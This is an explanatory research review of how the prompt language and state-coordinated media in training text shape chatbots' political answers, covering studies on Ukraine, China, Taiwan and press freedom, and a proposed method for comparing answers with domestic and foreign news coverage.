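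The similar answers in five languages also count against the claim that models follow each language's media or public. Weeber and colleagues cite surveys in which average political views vary considerably between European countries, but the models didn't reproduce those differences.

### When languages line up with the sides in a war

The effect is easier to interpret when each side in a conflict has its own language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements came in ten pairs, including one in which one statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion and the other on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores in total.

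The balance is a model's average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus its average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It runs from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (complete agreement with Russia's). Averaged over the three models, it was negative in every language.

| Language of the statements | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
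| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Chupilkin gave each country the average balance of its official languages, then compared this with public opinion and government policy. The balance leaned more towards Russia in countries where more people viewed Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.569 across 35 countries) and where governments supported Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.384 across 183 countries). Among 41 donors, those whose balance leaned more towards Russia gave Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.707).

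These correlations fit the idea that models absorb the views common in each language's text, but Russian is a poor fit. Its balance is only about three points closer to Russia's side than the average country's, and Mandarin's is closer still. If Russian state media dominated the models' answers in Russian, the Russian score should stand out more. One reason it doesn't may be that exiled Russian journalists and many Ukrainians also write in Russian.

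Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have spread into training text in many languages, citing research by Waight and colleagues on state-coordinated media. He did not trace any of the models' views to training text.

The test is also about a war between two states. Most Ukrainian-language writing about the invasion probably takes Ukraine's side, so the language can roughly indicate a position. Hindi and English can't do this for India's citizenship law, because supporters and opponents write in both languages. If a model's answer changed between the two, that wouldn't show which side of the Indian debate the model had drawn on, or whether it had drawn on that debate at all.

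### Comparing the answers with the media

Steinert and Kazenwadel checked a model's answers against the news. They chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database. For each strike, they asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died, 50 times in each side's language. On average, the death tolls it gave were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

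When asked in the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened or to describe a different event. It did so in 50 Hebrew and 52 Turkish answers, compared with seven Arabic answers and no Kurdish ones. Some Turkish answers about Turkish airstrikes instead described how Kurdish militants had killed 13 Turkish citizens in a cave. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern.

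Steinert and Kazenwadel searched a news archive and found that death tolls in Arabic reports matched those in the conflict database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's tolls were significantly higher in both Arabic and Hebrew, so it wasn't repeating higher tolls from Arabic news. The researchers suggest that the model couldn't connect each strike with its own toll and substituted figures from deadlier, better-known attacks.

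The Turkish results fit the media explanation better. The archive contained a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes. If the training text had similarly few such reports, the model would have had little to repeat, which could explain the denials. The archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so Steinert and Kazenwadel couldn't compare the two sides' media in either conflict.

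Results on Taiwan also don't fit the simple explanation. Lim and Röttger found that models wrote more favourably about China's issues in Chinese, so one might expect their Chinese answers to be closer to Beijing's position on Taiwan too. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided both evasion and phrases that Ko associates with Beijing's claims.

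| Answers that passed, out of ten | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (American) | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (American) | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (American) | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat (Chinese) | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Chinese) | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Chinese) | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 (Chinese) | 5 | 6 |

Three Chinese models did worse in English. Ko suggests that their developers deliberately trained them to promote Beijing's position abroad, though he calls this explanation speculative. The evidence for any language effect is weak. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and Ko reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.046). An exact version of the test is more suitable for so few answers and gives p = 0.125. Ko also writes that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent across languages, but in his results five passed and failed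 the same questions in both.

A more basic problem for anyone interested in domestic debate is that the test by Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, treats one position on sovereignty as correct. Under the scoring rules as written, any answer containing the phrase "One China principle" fails, even if it attributes the principle to Beijing. Taiwan's own governments have differed over what "one China" means and whether the two sides ever reached a consensus on it, and a model could lose points even if it described that disagreement well.

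*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) comes closer to testing a domestic dispute. In May 2019, a group of Ukrainian civic organisations published a list of "red lines" that the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, must not cross. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version and asked it, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, to analyse the document.

The two analyses gave the same basic facts, including Zelensky's 73% of the vote. In Russian, the model called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and the document a "manifesto of limited sovereignty". In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and the document a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty". Smirnov considers the Russian version close to Russian state narratives about Ukrainian activists, and the Ukrainian version close to Western liberal political science.

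The model had the same document each time, so different search results are unlikely to explain the contrast. But it translated the document before analyzing it, so it had a Russian text in one conversation and a Ukrainian one in the other when it wrote its analysis. Smirnov also ran only one conversation in each language and coded both himself. Wording and chance can change a single answer a lot, so the contrast might be smaller in a larger sample. A later version of the study also tested Claude Opus and found that the strength of the effect varied between models, according to an AI-generated summary in PulseAugur's *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*.

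The Russian answer's resemblance to Russian state media doesn't prove that its arguments came from there. The objection in that answer was that unelected activists were trying to restrict a president with a large mandate. A Ukrainian supporter of Zelensky could have said the same in either language. To trace the argument's origin, Smirnov would have needed to compare the answer with Ukraine's Russian-language press as well as Russia's.

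### Translation and weaker language skills

A bad translation could by itself make a model's answers differ between languages. Amayuelas and colleagues used one AI-generated translation of their prompts for each language. An automated check found the most problems in Swahili and in the short words that specified which side the model should take. All 11 models received the same translations, so shared translation errors could partly explain why their results were similar.

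Each prompt used one of several near-synonyms, such as "about" or "regarding", which partly tests whether the wording of the translation could explain the language effect. Switching between these words moved the neutral point by 0.163, more than half the 0.284 shift from switching languages. Switching models moved it by 0.085. A second translation would have to change the answers considerably more than the synonyms did to explain the whole effect.

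To test more directly whether the official translations of the Political Compass caused the differences between languages, Levy Yeyati and colleagues made new Spanish and French translations. The broad differences remained, so the official translations can't be solely responsible. But rewording the questions or using another questionnaire changed the size of some differences and occasionally reversed their direction. These results are good evidence that answers vary with language, but they also give reason to distrust any single estimate of how much they vary.

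Weaker skill in smaller languages could produce a misleading pattern in Chupilkin's results. Suppose a model scores pro-Russian statements at 15 out of 100 and pro-Ukrainian ones at 85 when it understands them, which gives a balance of −70 (the first score minus the second). If it understands only half the statements in a small language and scores the rest at 50, the balance shrinks to −35. The model would seem to have moved towards Russia, although it had only become less certain.

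This might help explain why Sango, a language with little text online, scores closest to Russia's side. It could also inflate the correlation with UN votes if countries with smaller languages were more likely to abstain. But it can't explain why Mandarin scores closer to Russia's side than Swedish does, since models learn from far more Chinese text than Swedish. Chupilkin could check for it by adding statements unrelated to the war that models should firmly accept or reject. If those scores also moved towards 50 in Sango, weak comprehension would be the likely cause.

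The airstrike test is less vulnerable to this objection. The reported death toll was lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts, even though Turkish has far more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. The amount of text in each language is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the difference.

### Guessing who is asking

A model may treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's nationality. If it assumes that a Ukrainian speaker is Ukrainian, it might choose words that Ukrainians would find familiar. Its answers could then differ between languages even if it drew on the same sources for both. Smirnov acknowledges that his results could reflect this kind of adaptation.

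Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe an experiment by Helwe and colleagues that varied both the language of the Political Compass test and a nationality assigned to the model. Language moved the scores about two and a half times as far as nationality did. The smaller effect of nationality may not apply to the user's nationality, because telling a model to answer as a French person is different from giving it evidence that the user is French. A better test would have users state where they live, in several languages. If someone writing in English who mentioned living in Kyiv got much the same answer as someone writing in Ukrainian, the model would probably be responding to the presumed audience.

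Training after the model has learned from its original text could also matter. Smirnov suggests that developers may have used people with different political views to rate answers in each language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that models' assessments of political figures varied with both the prompt language and the region where the model was made. Kim and Kim (2025) found in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* that answers about East Asian disputes depended on both the model's training and the language of the question.

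Adapting a model to a language community doesn't guarantee that it will share the community's politics. *Friend or Foe?* (Klynina, 2026) tested open models, including versions adapted for particular language communities, on Russian disinformation narratives and found that the adaptation did not reliably predict a model's political line.

### Languages that several countries share

Even if a model followed the press in the language of the question, the language often wouldn't identify a country. A question in Spanish could lead it to Mexican, Argentine or Spanish newspapers. Chupilkin's country scores have the same limitation, because countries with the same official languages get the same score whatever their newspapers publish. When he merged those countries, the correlations with public opinion, UN votes and aid remained, so repeated scores alone don't explain them, but the scores still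 describe languages rather than national presses.

Many countries also have more than one language. Chupilkin's score for the Central African Republic combines Sango with French, which many other countries also use. It gives the two languages equal weight, regardless of how many people read the news in each. A similar average for India would combine languages whose newspapers may disagree about the citizenship law.

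Comparing versions of the same language could be a better test. Ko wrote his Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, instead of the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Models may associate Traditional characters with Taiwanese users or text, which might be why some did better in Chinese than in English. Ko proposes repeating the questions in Simplified characters. That would leave the wording almost unchanged, so translation and weak language skills would be unlikely explanations for any difference. It still wouldn't show whether the model was drawing on text from each place or adjusting its answers to the user's likely location.

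## Tracing answers to the news a model was trained on

If a chatbot praises China's political system more in Chinese than in English, Chinese newspapers might be the reason. To show this, researchers need evidence that the newspapers' articles were in the training text, that the model learned from them, that learning from such articles changes a model's answers, and that the chatbots people use show the same change. Each of these can be true without the next. For example, a model can train on an article and retain almost nothing from it, or learn to recite a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that promotes it.

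In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to cover all four steps with six studies. Five examine state-coordinated media in China, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. The sixth compares 37 countries. The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that no single study could prove the claim and that their argument rests on the combination.

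### Looking for state-coordinated text

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers instead searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text in many languages, derived from Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese documents with two sets of state-coordinated articles described in Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*. One set contains 530,694 newspaper articles that the researchers traced to government scripts, and the other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

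Their software looked for overlapping runs of five words. The sentence "the committee met in Beijing on Friday" contains three such runs, starting with "the committee met in Beijing". Two unrelated documents may share one run by chance but are unlikely to share many. This method can find a reprint with a new headline or a few cut paragraphs, but it will miss an article that makes the same argument in different words.

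About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The higher figure matters more for political answers, since a model presumably learns about the Communist Party mainly from text that mentions it.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* found that only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a search by web address would have missed most of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* identifies state media by outlet, and found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb collections of web text. In Uyghur, they made up 17.8% of all the web text. That count includes an outlet's articles on any subject, even football results, and leaves out copies on other sites, so it can't be compared directly with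 the 1.64%. State media in a language can also belong to a state other than the one where its speakers live. For example, Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, has published in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That implies only about 76,000 Wikipedia documents, although Chinese Wikipedia has more than a million articles. The ratio is therefore high partly because the collection included so little of Wikipedia.

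A match doesn't show what a document's writer thinks. A blog post that quotes several paragraphs of an official article to mock it would match, and so might a page that quotes the same speech as the article. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is "not perfect". Still, state text is likely to be common on the web, because state outlets don't depend on subscriptions and so rarely put their articles behind a paywall.

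### Completing phrases from memory

CulturaX may differ from the training data OpenAI or Anthropic used. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, describes a test of whether commercial models had learned state-coordinated text. The researchers gave the models the first half of a 20-word phrase and asked them to continue it. They used 2,000 phrases, half of them distinctive of state-coordinated media and half taken from general Chinese web text.

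Software then counted the characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real one, and divided that count by the length. A continuation that scored below 0.4 counted as memorized. If the real ending had 20 characters, a continuation with seven wrong characters would score 0.35, so "memorized" includes some fairly loose matches.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the phrases from general web text.

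But official language is formulaic, so someone who has read a lot of Chinese government prose could finish many of its sentences without having seen the particular article. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for controlled research on memorization, notes that, in general, it is hard to tell from outside whether a model memorized a sentence because training repeated it or because the sentence is simple. The phrases from general web text are a fair comparison only if they are about as easy to guess as the official ones.

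Still, a model that guesses the ending from the style must have learned the style somewhere. The test is decent evidence that commercial models had learned the language of Chinese state media, and weaker evidence that they had trained on any given article. It doesn't show that this language affects how they answer questions about China.

### Adding state news to a model's training

In an experiment, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 13B further on different Chinese texts. They chose this model because its original training text contained little or no Chinese state media, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Multi-part case study on China’s media*.

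| Text added to the model's training | Chinese | From state-controlled media | Scripted by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text from CulturaX | Yes | A small part | A small part |
| Unscripted news | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scripted news | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, each copy answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. The researchers measured how often its answer was more favourable than that of a baseline model without the extra text, so 50% would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was nearly 80%. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted news and then general web text.

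The 80% would be hard to interpret on its own. Llama 2 had learned relatively little Chinese, so training it on more Chinese text of any kind might change how it writes about China. The copy trained on general web text controls for this, but that text includes recipes and product reviews, and has much less about politics than news does.

Unscripted news on the same topics is therefore the most important comparison. If the scripted articles were about Xi Jinping and the unscripted ones about traffic, the scripted set might have a larger effect just because it mentioned Xi more often. Matching the topics rules out that explanation, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from what the government's script says about those topics.

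Even this comparison understates the effect of state control, because the unscripted articles also come from government-controlled outlets, whose editors know what they can't print. Measuring the whole effect would require Chinese-language news from outlets the government doesn't control, and much of that news is foreign coverage.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to commercial models either. The researchers warn in Good Authority that models are more strongly influenced by recently added documents, and in this experiment the state articles were added last. The articles also weren't mixed with other text, whereas only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's political answers, but not how much it changed GPT-4o's.

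For example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered that it is. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country and used the party's term "people's democracy". The second answer contains a recognisable official argument, which is better evidence of a source than its more favourable tone.

The added Chinese text also affected answers in other languages, most of all Japanese and Traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the Simplified Chinese used on the mainland. English answers changed less than Chinese ones. This complicates any test that uses a model's English answers as a neutral baseline, because if state news moves the English and Chinese answers in the same direction, the gap between them will be smaller than the full effect of the news.

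### Comparing answers in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o or Claude, so Waight and colleagues checked whether commercial models are more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, as the experiment suggests they would be if they had learned from state-coordinated media.

In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each prompt had used. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. This second result makes it unlikely that the model is simply more complimentary about everything in Chinese.

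LLM judges then compared answers from four models. One set of questions came from the researchers. Another contained 822 political questions that users had asked chatbots in Chinese. GPT-4o translated these into English. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge found the Chinese answer more favourable to China.

| | Researchers' questions | Real users' questions |
|---|---|---|
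| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | about 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% | nearly 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% | – |

GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models. This isn't ideal, but GPT-4o's figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the human one. GPT-4o had a larger gap than Claude 3 Sonnet on the researchers' questions and a smaller one on real users' questions. The gap therefore seems real, but how the models rank depends on what people ask.

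A model adapting to a presumed Chinese user could show a gap on questions about China and none on questions about Canada, so the comparison with other countries doesn't rule out that explanation. But Waight and colleagues also found the gap on questions about Russia and North Korea. Training text would explain this more easily than adaptation to Chinese users would, because Chinese state media tend to cover both countries more favorably than the Western press does.

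Developers' safety training is another possible cause of favourable answers. Osmonbekov describes a study in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in different countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the board used identical prompts and ran the tests from Australia. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand or Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. A model can therefore withhold criticism of a government because of the country's speech laws, whatever it learned from that country's newspapers. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

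### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study extends the comparison beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. This rule excludes widely shared languages such as Spanish and Arabic. The researchers gave four models 6,051 prompts about leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

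Local-language answers favoured the government more, compared with English ones, in countries with less press freedom. In countries where the index rates the situation as "very serious", judges found Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer more favourable than its English one 75% of the time. In countries rated "good", they did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. In some of the freest countries, the local-language answers were slightly less favourable than the English ones.

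In those last countries, a free domestic press reports small scandals and unpopular budgets that foreign correspondents often ignore. A model trained on its reporting might well be more critical of the government in the local language. The slight negative results would then reflect domestic debate, but this is only a guess because the researchers didn't trace these answers to documents.

The researchers describe the result as correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. A model that writes Turkmen poorly might give a vague answer, which a judge could rate as more favourable than a critical answer in English. The government might also be popular, although expressed support is hard to interpret where criticism is dangerous.

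State control can also affect web text that the state did not coordinate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training text. The paper notes that most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the state's. Ordinary Russian websites will therefore lean the same way on those subjects. If so, removing every article from a state outlet would still leave one-sided text. This fits the general claim about media control but makes it harder to attribute the effect to scripted news. Training two copies of TildeOpen, one with the filter and one without, would help to separate the effect of scripted news from that of broader media control.

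### Repeating the tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had retired most of the models it tested. So the researchers repeated the audits on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a correlation of −0.89 with the share of answers that favoured the government more in the local language. The 38th country appears to be China, whose result comes from a separate set of questions, according to *Cross-National Audit*.

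That is a very strong correlation, but it is between country averages. Each one combines answers to about 135 questions, which removes most of the variation in individual answers.

All nine newer models tested in Chinese and English were more favourable to China in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest gap, at 59%. *Model Audit* explains that this was because its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

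To compare models directly, the researchers had judges choose between answers from different models in the same language, and combined these choices with the comparisons between languages. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for turning the results of many contests into one ranking. It gives each competitor a strength $\lambda$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

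In *Cross-Model Audit*, each competitor was one model answering in one language, and it won when a judge found its answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of an average competitor. Those odds imply that its answer would be judged more favourable than an average competitor's about 98% of the time. In a test that compared only languages, it would have looked like the least affected of the nine models.

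The repeat differs from the original in ways that affect some results. The original sent refusals to the judge, where they usually lost, while the repeat drops any question that the model refused in either language. In the comparison of countries, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's figures may leave out the most sensitive questions. But a panel of six models judged most of the repeat's answers, which is better than relying on a judge from the same developer.

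Newer models also completed many more of the memorized phrases, though some of the increase may come from changes to the test. They could write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 64, which gave them more chances to produce a match because the software looked for the best one anywhere in the reply. Unlike the older models, they were also told to continue the text without commenting on it. Comparing state phrases with general web phrases within one model avoids these problems, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the web phrases.

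The repeat is good evidence that the gap between languages has lasted. It adds less to the causal argument, because the experiment that changed a model's training text still relies on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

### When local text carries the government's view

These results cast doubt on using local-language text as a stand-in for domestic debate. A model that answers a question about the Communist Party entirely from mainland Chinese text would have a domestic share of 100%, but it could still repeat the government's case and include little of what Chinese people argue about among themselves. In a country with a freer press, the same reliance on local text might produce a better account of the debate.

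The user can't easily tell which has happened. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, says that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A reader of Xuexi Qiangguo knows who publishes it, but a chatbot user sees the same argument without the publisher's name. The reposts in CulturaX suggest that the name was often missing before training began.

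This effect can occur without anyone planning it. The researchers found no evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they controlled the press. They do expect governments to start trying to influence chatbots this way, now that the effect is known.

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up state media after training. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, an audit for NewsGuard, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that 11 AI tools repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference to the sources and systems that the tools rely on in each language. Because they tested whole products, their results can't separate what a model learned in training from what it found through search.

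### Models with open training text

Some developers publish the text they trained on, which removes the need for a substitute such as CulturaX. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used three such families of models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each training dataset and had a language model label their positions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the dataset's stance is

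$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

With 60 documents in favour and 40 against, for example, the stance is 0.2. The researchers measured each model's own stance with the 239 voting-advice statements that Weeber and colleagues also used. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between a model's stances and those of its dataset was 0.88. Pythia, which had given many invalid answers, had the only correlation that was not statistically significant, at 0.66.

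This is weaker evidence than it looks that models take their politics from their training text, because the datasets used for the main stage of training were very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore also resemble a dataset it wasn't trained on. If Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with OLMo 3's, then Falcon 2's stances must correlate with OLMo 3's dataset at 0.71 or higher. Ceron and colleagues say their results are associative and don't show that changing the data would change the model.

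They also describe a study by Xu and colleagues that comes closer to examining a single country's debate. The researchers searched training text for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and found a strong correlation between the political stances in those documents and those in the models' answers. Neither study separates domestic from foreign writing.

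Other researchers try to estimate which documents influenced a particular answer. Some methods calculate how the answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. Others identify documents that the model represents in a similar way to the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view of a document's influence. It also warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, which is a real temptation in a political dispute.

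Researchers could test where a model's answers come from more directly if its training text were open. Ceron and colleagues used the web addresses in open training datasets to count articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. Researchers could use the same addresses to find articles about India's citizenship law and calculate what share came from Indian outlets. They could then train one copy of a model further on the Indian articles and another on the same number of foreign ones, all in English and matched by topic, and ask both copies what Indians disagree about.

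## Comparing the content of answers with domestic and foreign coverage

Anyone can compare an answer with what domestic and foreign outlets have published, whereas few testers can retrain a model to find out where its answers come from. This comparison is the most direct test of which debate an answer reflects, because it is based on the answer's arguments. Checking citations isn't enough, since an answer can cite domestic outlets but frame the issue as foreign outlets do, or the reverse.

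The comparison shows whether an answer resembles domestic or foreign coverage, but not which one it came from, because some Indian websites share The Guardian's view of the citizenship law. But for someone who wants to know what Indians are arguing about, whether the answer includes their arguments matters more than where the model got them.

### Finding what separates the two kinds of coverage

The tester picks one dispute and builds two reference corpora, one from domestic outlets and one from foreign outlets. Both should cover the same dates, because people's claims change as a dispute develops. The domestic corpus also needs to include outlets from opposing camps, or the tester will be treating one camp's arguments as the whole debate.

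The next step is to split the articles into claims that make sense on their own, so that "He opposed it" becomes "The education minister opposed the school closures". *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes using language models to do this for 269,001 articles from Russian and Ukrainian state media. The models extracted about 14 claims per article from Russian media in Russian and 24 per article from Ukrainian media in Ukrainian. Even 200 articles per side would yield thousands of claims, so most of this work has to be automated.

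The tester also records the people each article quotes, the terms it uses and its frames. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) offers a model for comparing people and events. It compares the tone in which Albanian outlets cover the same public figures, and for each event it counts the outlets that reported it and the active outlets that didn't. Omissions are worth counting because foreign coverage may differ from domestic coverage mostly in what it leaves out.

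Most claims will appear on both sides and are no use for telling them apart. To find the ones that are useful, suppose a claim appears in $a$ of $A$ domestic articles and $b$ of $B$ foreign ones. The log-odds ratio is

$$L = \log\frac{a+0.5}{A-a+0.5} - \log\frac{b+0.5}{B-b+0.5}$$

The added halves prevent division by zero when one side never makes the claim. If 30 of 200 domestic articles and 2 of 200 foreign ones make a claim, $L$ is about 2.65, so the odds of finding it in a domestic article are about 14 times the odds of finding it in a foreign one. The tester keeps claims with a large positive or negative $L$ and drops the rest.

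Finally, the tester splits the chatbot's answer into claims and looks for each one in both corpora. *WikiGap* (2025) describes InfoGap, which compares Wikipedia articles in two languages in a similar way. It splits both articles into facts, uses an embedding model to find likely matches, and sorts the facts into those found in both articles and those found in only one. For example, both articles might describe oolong as a semi-oxidised Chinese tea, while only the English one mentions that American restaurants serve it.

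The choice of facts can slant a text even if every fact is true. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) reports that researchers used InfoGap on about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian. They found that the Russian edition included a disproportionate number of facts with negative connotations.

### An invented example

Suppose a country plans to close small village schools. Its own newspapers argue about bus journeys, teachers' pay and which party's mayors will lose schools. Foreign newspapers mostly cover the plan as a threat to a linguistic minority. A chatbot's answer about the dispute contains 12 claims.

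| Where the claim appears | Claims in the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both corpora | 6 | The government plans to close 200 schools |
| Domestic corpus only | 1 | Some children would spend two hours a day on a bus |
| Foreign corpus only | 4 | The plan is part of a campaign against the minority |
| Neither | 1 | A neighbouring country dropped a similar plan |

If $D$ is the number of claims found only in domestic coverage and $F$ the number found only in foreign coverage, a simple index is

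$$I = \frac{D-F}{D+F} = \frac{1-4}{1+4} = -0.6$$

The index runs from −1, when all the distinguishing claims are foreign, to 1, when all are domestic. It is an illustration, not an established measure, but it has the same form as Ceron and colleagues' stance score for training text.

A second figure shows how much of the domestic debate the answer includes. The two figures can differ. If the domestic corpus contains ten distinctive claims, an answer with one of them and no distinctive foreign claims would score a perfect 1 on the index but include only a tenth of the domestic claims.

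The score of −0.6 is based on only five claims. If a coin toss had decided whether each claim was domestic or foreign, the score would be −0.6 or lower about 19% of the time. A tester would therefore need to pool many answers, preferably to differently worded questions.

A claim found in neither corpus might be made up, or it might come from an encyclopedia, an article outside the chosen dates or a minority-language newspaper that the tester left out. Someone has to check where such claims come from, because having many of them could mean that the domestic corpus is too narrow.

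### What the index would look like for known sources

A score of −0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what an answer based wholly on foreign coverage would score. The tester can find out by giving a model only foreign articles, asking it the same question, and scoring its answer. Repeating this with only domestic articles gives the other end of the scale. Neither set of articles should be in the reference corpora, because the answers would then match the corpora too easily.

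The two ends probably won't be −1 and 1, because the model may add things it learned in training and the software will mismatch some claims. Suppose answers based on domestic articles average 0.5 and those based on foreign articles average −0.7. An answer's position between them is

$$P = \frac{I-I_F}{I_D-I_F} = \frac{-0.6-(-0.7)}{0.5-(-0.7)} \approx 0.08$$

The chatbot's answer is then 8% of the way from a typical foreign-based answer to a typical domestic-based one. If the two kinds of calibration answer scored about the same, the test couldn't distinguish domestic from foreign coverage of that dispute, and the tester should stop.

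### Matching a claim without adopting it

An answer may mention a claim in order to reject it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports on an audit that counted such answers separately. In 16.6% of responses, the chatbots endorsed the outlet's claims, repeated them uncritically or presented its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% dealt with the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked false claims in some way. Software that only looked for matching claims could have counted many of that 52% as propaganda.

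The tester should record whether the answer asserts each claim, attributes it to someone or rejects it. In the school example, "The plan is an attack on the minority" asserts the claim, while "Foreign newspapers describe the plan as an attack on the minority" attributes it to the newspapers.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, made similar distinctions for five models. They scored separately whether a model reproduced arguments matching Kremlin narratives, gave the Kremlin's perspective without corrective context, and cited known propaganda outlets. The rates were substantially lower than earlier, smaller studies suggest, and such answers were particularly rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. A test of foreign frames should use ordinary questions too, because models tend to give a foreign argument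 when a question is designed to draw one out.

Some claims match only in part. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) uses an updated version of the InfoGap method, with GPT-5.6 Terra checking possible matches, and counts a passage as matched if at least one candidate fact passes the check. Disagreements arose mainly when the English document contained only part of the passage's information. The claim "The plan would close 200 schools, mostly to weaken the minority" combines a plan that both domestic and foreign newspapers report with a motive that only foreign newspapers report. Unless the software separates the two, it may count the whole sentence as shared.

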